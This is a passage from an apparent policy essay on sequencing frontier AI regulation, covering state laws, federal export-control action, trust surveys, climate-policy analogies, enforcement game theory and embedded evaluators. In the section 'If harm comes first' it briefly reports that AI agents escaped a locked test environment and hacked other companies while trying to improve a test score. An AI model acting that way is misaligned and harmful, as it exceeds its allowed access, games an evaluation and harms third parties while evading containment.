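Developers can still reasonably doubt that the laws will last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, which gives Congress about 18 months from the signing to block them. In Colorado, opponents of an AI law took about two years to get it replaced, before it had taken effect.

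The states have tried to influence the design of a federal replacement. California may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least equivalent. Illinois will accept a federal regime only if that regime also requires independent audits. The voluntary federal reviews that began in 2026 would not meet that condition.

### Enforcement without a frontier AI law

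In June 2026, the US government acted against a frontier developer faster than any of these laws allow. President Trump signed an executive order that month calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

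Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works as a licensing system, regardless of the order's wording. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

No state law could have removed a model from the market as the Commerce Department did when it took two products off sale for 19 days. California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but collecting a penalty would take an investigation and probably years of litigation. Losing 19 days of sales would cost a leading developer far more than that penalty. Developers now have good reason to think the federal government can and will act.

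This is almost the reverse of an unenforceable rule, because officials could punish developers but had published no safety standard for them to follow. A company cannot feel obliged to obey a requirement it cannot read, and without a standard it cannot show that officials treated it worse than a competitor. Levi, Sacks and Tyler's model, in which consistent and fair enforcement builds trust in government, would predict some loss of legitimacy here even as enforcement becomes more credible. If a federal statute followed, developers might distrust any agency with power over releases, or they might welcome a law that tells them what the agency can demand. No published survey of developers shows which reaction is more common.

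State officials have also acted without a frontier AI law. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, among other grounds. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits. A hundred violations at that rate would equal California's maximum for one breach of SB 53, and ChatGPT has a very large number of users. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October.

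The Florida suit relies on harm to consumers, which courts already know how to assess. Consumer protection laws are a poor substitute for rules on catastrophic risk, which are meant to prevent harm before it happens. But they affect the argument about legitimacy, because a developer that has just defended itself against nine states is unlikely to conclude from a year without enforcement under SB 53 that governments never enforce the law.

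### What the public thinks of the regulators

Few people have probably followed any of this closely, but surveys give a rough idea of what they expected before most of it happened. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey conducted in 25 countries in the spring of 2025. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 53% trusted the EU and 37% trusted the United States. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government to do so and 47% did not.

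The differences between countries were much larger, from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Greece was already covered by the AI Act, so a strict law had not produced much trust there. The answers probably reflect what people think of their governments in general, as Levi, Sacks and Tyler's work on African countries would suggest. If so, one neglected AI rule is unlikely to change them much.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. This is evidence against the worry, based on Murray Edelman's work, that the public has lost interest because passing laws reassured them.

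Both surveys came before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began and California passed SB 53, so they cannot show how enforcement, or the lack of it, affects trust, but they do provide a baseline. If Pew repeated its question in 2027, researchers could compare Europeans who had heard about the postponed high-risk rules with those who had not. A similar comparison in the United States would be harder because Americans' answers also depend on which party holds the White House.

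## In what order frontier AI rules could be passed

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois start with duties that are fairly easy to check. Congress has not yet passed one, but Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and want to legislate. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes a Columbia University professor who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

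Lawmakers could wait to pass rules until officials can check compliance, or start with disclosure rules and add audits and limits later. They could also fund an agency before giving it rules to enforce, pass a full set of rules with a later start date, or write companies' voluntary commitments into law. Different duties could follow different orders.

### Waiting until officials can check

Legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue for waiting because mistakes in early statutes last. Companies organise themselves around a law, and the people who help them comply then have a reason to defend it. For example, several bills use computing power to decide which models to cover, and a threshold meant for a few exceptional models will eventually catch many ordinary ones. In the meantime, courts can apply existing law on negligence, defective products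 and defamation.

China's experience shows how quickly AI rules can become outdated. On 25 November 2022 it issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and China had new rules for generative AI in force by August 2023. *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) presents this as a warning about legislating early. But the first rules did not stop China from adding new ones within nine months, though Congress would struggle to act that quickly.

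Dickinson and Frazier also make a version of the erosion claim, arguing that requiring audits without paying for experts to assess them gives only the appearance of oversight and weakens public trust. Their example is the environmental impact statement, which American law requires for many projects and which can cost $250,000 to $2 million. Government auditors found little information on whether the process is worth its cost, which is evidence of possible waste but not of lost trust.

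The main objection to waiting is that courts usually act after the harm. A company whose model helped kill thousands of people could not fully compensate the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent. Dickinson and Frazier accept temporary, targeted statutes for truly new systemic risks, and catastrophic risk from frontier AI is an obvious candidate. Waiting may also delay the compliance-verification tools that lawmakers are waiting for, since few companies will pay for them before there is a rule to comply with.

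### Disclosure, then audits, then limits

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called existing transparency laws insufficient and asked for "more serious and binding regulation", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would build on disclosure by keeping the published safety frameworks that California and New York require and adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

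Illinois has already taken the second step by requiring auditors to check, from 2028, whether developers followed the law and their own frameworks. The Massachusetts Senate passed a provision that would go further by having evaluators test the models themselves for catastrophic risk. In early December 2026 the provision was stuck in negotiations with the state's House, and it will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

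Acemoglu and Jackson's model supports tightening rules in small steps rather than imposing a sudden ban, provided that officials catch some breaches at every step. Disclosure rules meet this condition because anyone can notice a missing document. Limits on how developers use their models internally would not meet it unless someone could see inside the company.

### Weak first steps in climate policy

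Climate policy is a well-studied example of weak measures that led to stronger ones. Many economists consider a price on carbon emissions the cheapest way to cut them, but the industries that would pay it are organised, unlike the people who would benefit. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, observe that California and the EU adopted climate policies in a sequence that built economic interest groups that favour cutting emissions and made clean technology cheaper.

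*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked in Germany and California. In 2000 Germany began guaranteeing renewable generators a fixed price. Solar power then needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour, but its cost fell steeply as the industry grew. The policy also created manufacturers and investors who defended it against the large utilities. Officials at the environment ministry had gained experience by running a smaller scheme in the 1990s. Germany later raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%, and California raised its target from 20% to 33%.

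Some early measures also created obstacles to stricter ones. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that German renewable energy companies opposed a stricter carbon price because it would have replaced their subsidies. Exemptions for older, dirtier plants have also proved hard to remove. Other concessions were temporary. The EU gave away almost all its emission allowances when it began carbon trading, but later made power companies buy theirs at auction. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle interviewed 19 experts on EU policy for *Starting low, reaching high?* (2020) and concluded that compensating reluctant parties may make later tightening easier.

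California and Germany might have tightened their policies anyway, and Pahle and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove one step caused the next. The comparison with AI is also limited because officials ran these schemes, and in Germany a surcharge on electricity prices paid for the support. The evidence therefore favours modest rules that work over rules that officials ignore.

Subsidies also create more beneficiaries than a duty to publish documents does. In Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, the legal scholar Eric Biber recommends starting with targeted subsidies because investors will then defend the policy. The closest equivalent for AI would be public money for testing laboratories and independent evaluators, which would then have a reason to support stricter rules but might later defend their own audits against better alternatives.

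A switch to stricter measures can also come too late. Peng's *What About Emissions?* describes a model of the American energy system in which subsidies come first and a carbon price follows. If the switch happens within ten years, the carbon price in 2050 has to be 11% higher than with a carbon price throughout. If it happens after twenty years, the price has to be up to 40% higher, or 67% higher if the early subsidies were also inconsistent.

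Frontier AI law could stall in a similar way. OpenAI has proposed writing the state laws into federal law and then barring the states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic wants state rules to stay in force unless Congress passes a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal, Quartz (2026) reports.

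Anthropic's proposals could also set a ceiling. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the catastrophes that developers must assess, so the draft would make a reporting threshold the minimum for blocking a model.

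### Funding the agency first

A sunrise clause delays enforcement until certain conditions hold. In The Fulcrum's *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Frazier distinguishes this from an ordinary start date because officials must first check that the agency has staff and funding, that the government has consulted the companies, and that the people affected understand the rule. Frazier claims that enforcing complex laws before these conditions are met "undermines legitimacy" but gives no evidence. New York City's hiring law does show the practical problem, since the agency enforcing it received no new money and missed most of the possible violations that state auditors later found.

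An open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", applies similar reasoning to a slowdown in AI development. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* argues that without this groundwork, governments would be unable to coordinate in time or would have to use much worse methods.

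Opponents can stop a law with a sunrise clause from taking effect by keeping the clause's conditions from being met. If a law starts only when the agency has 30 qualified staff, a legislature can block it by paying for 12, without voting to repeal it. Voters would meanwhile believe that the law protected them, as in Murray Edelman's account of symbolic legislation. A condition requiring a reliable safety test would be even easier to block, because developers have much of the expertise and could dispute every test.

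Lawmakers could reduce this risk by charging developers for the agency's costs, as Illinois does, and by setting a final date on which the law starts even if the agency isn't ready. In that case, though, the law would start without adequate enforcement, which the clause was meant to prevent.

### Passing the full rule with a later start

Colorado and the EU both passed broad AI laws with later start dates, and Illinois did the same with its audit requirement. This approach is attractive because a majority for strict rules may not last. If Congress could agree on limits in 2027 but not in 2029, it would make sense to pass them in 2027. A fixed start date also gives companies, standards bodies and regulators a deadline to work towards. According to Peng, starting with easy measures works only if the later switch to hard ones is credible, and writing the switch into law is one way to make it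 credible.

Colorado replaced its AI law before the duties began, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The EU kept its duties for general-purpose models, for which only the fines started later, but the small number of developers and their code of practice may explain that equally well. Still, delaying the penalties looks safer than delaying the duties, because companies that have already paid to comply have less to gain from a repeal.

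### Writing voluntary commitments into law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk were unacceptable. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

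Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles without a law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It has also delayed training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

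The argument for starting with voluntary commitments is that a company can show that a rule is workable before others have to follow it. Amodei also thinks good practices spread as companies compete for staff, because candidates who turn down a company tell it why. Companies break no law when they abandon a commitment, so failed commitments should do less damage to respect for later laws than an ignored statute would.

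Amodei concedes the main objection, that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk. Companies that write the first version of a rule may also make it too mild. Anthropic's 14 days are far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for the law. Anthropic's influence is also a political problem. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for the proposals outside the company, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

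### One careful developer and one careless one

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, which Bhattacharya and Daouk used to explain how an unenforced law can hurt those who obey it.

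Suppose a law makes developers wait 90 days before they use a much stronger model to build the next one. The table gives invented yearly profits in billions of dollars, with developer A's first. If neither developer waits, both earn less than if both wait, because they spend more on the race and suffer from the public reaction to accidents.

| | B waits | B does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
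| A does not wait | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

Without a law, neither waits and each earns $6 billion. With an enforced law, both wait and each earns $10 billion. If nobody enforces the law, A is careful and waits anyway, but B doesn't. A earns $4 billion, $2 billion less than with no law, and B earns $12 billion. A could reasonably refuse to obey the next rule until it saw proof of enforcement, even if it still respected the legislature.

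Breaking the law earns B an extra $2 billion whatever A does, so B will obey only if the expected penalty is higher than that. If the chance of detection is 10%, the fine has to exceed $20 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not change B's decision even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $2.1 billion for a company with $70 billion in sales, which is barely enough if B is sure to be caught.

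The model fits duties that make a company lose its lead. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could use up most of a lead. Long tests before release and limits on using new models for research have the same effect. Companies that ignore these duties gain an advantage over those that comply.

Publishing a framework, registering with the state or reporting an incident confidentially takes little effort and gives competitors no lead, so an unenforced version of these rules would do careful companies little harm. The same is true of a rule requiring developers to protect their models from theft, because a developer benefits from that protection whatever its rivals do. Safeguards against misuse are a mixed case, because a developer that refuses dangerous requests may lose some customers to a more permissive rival but doesn't fall behind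 in research.

The table also leaves out developers that the law doesn't reach. An American law could make A and B wait while a Chinese company carried on. To address this, Amodei proposes combining regulation with strict controls on chip exports to China, but this would work only if the controls were effective.

### Employees who could report a breach

In Acemoglu and Jackson's whistle-blowing model, people who have broken the law themselves stay silent because a report would expose them. This could apply inside an AI company. Suppose 20 employees know their company broke a safety rule, and officials have a 5% chance of discovering the breach without a report. Four of the 20 took part and will not report it. Each of the other 16 has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. Officials then have about a 58% chance of finding out.

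If the rule is so broad that 16 of the 20 have broken it, only four can safely report, and the chance falls to about 23%. This could happen if the rule required a written record every time someone used an unreleased model. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, Acemoglu and Jackson suggest decriminalising common minor offences so that more people will help the authorities with serious ones. For AI companies, this suggests narrow duties and immunity for employees who report breaches that they took part in.

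The model fits employees less well than it fits business partners. SB 53's penalties fall on the company, so an engineer who breaks the rule has less to fear from officials than a firm would. But an employee who holds $2 million in company shares would lose $200,000 if a scandal cut the price by 10%. Retaliation also deters employees from reporting problems. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes a 2024 open letter in which 13 former employees said that AI companies had punished people for speaking out. California's and Illinois's protections for safety staff address retaliation, but only a reward could offset lost share value.

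### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts who work inside an AI company could see much of what regulators cannot, such as whether staff used a new model for research during a waiting period. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

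Amodei wants the law to require such access at every frontier company. If evaluators raised the chance of detection from 10% to 60%, the fine needed to make developer B wait would fall from $20 billion to about $3.3 billion.

The evaluators cannot yet replace inspectors. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. A company that expected a damaging report could end the arrangement. Evaluators would count as enforcement capacity only if they had a legal right to stay, a duty to report violations to a regulator, and funding that the company doesn't control.

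The cost would be modest. California budgeted about $275,000 for each of its new Department of Justice posts. At that rate, six evaluators at each of six companies would cost about $10 million a year, although people with the right skills would probably cost more. Recruiting them may be harder than funding their salaries, because AI companies also want to hire them.

### If harm comes first

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score better on a security test. Harm can come before regulators are ready, so waiting has a downside even if passing an unenforceable rule also does some damage.

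Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Suppose also that officials won't be able to verify compliance for another four years, but that a rule passed now would reduce the risk by a fifth because careful developers would obey it without enforcement. Over those four years, the early rule would prevent $8 billion in expected losses.

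Suppose also that seeing this rule ignored makes developers less willing to obey the enforced rule that follows, which then cuts the risk by 70% instead of 80%. The loss is $1 billion a year, so the damage would have to last eight years to cancel out the early gain. If the damage faded within two years, as the quick response to French cookie fines suggests it might, the early rule would still be $6 billion ahead.

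The result changes if hardly anyone obeys the early rule. If the rule reduced the risk by only 2%, it would save $0.8 billion in four years, and less than a year of damage would cancel that. Developers are more likely to disobey a waiting period that makes them lose their lead than a duty to report incidents. They might also obey at first and then stop when they saw their rivals ignoring the rule.

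Delay is also more dangerous with AI than in Peng's climate model. In that model, a late switch to a carbon price still meets the same emissions target, at a higher cost, because deeper cuts later make up for the delay. A later AI law cannot undo a catastrophe or recover an AI model that someone has stolen and copied.

But rapid AI development also makes it more important to prepare for enforcement quickly. Anthropic took about a month to put evaluators in place after Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026. If a law gave evaluators a right of access to every frontier company, a mandatory waiting period could follow within months. Lawmakers would then not have to choose between an unenforceable limit now and an enforceable one years later.
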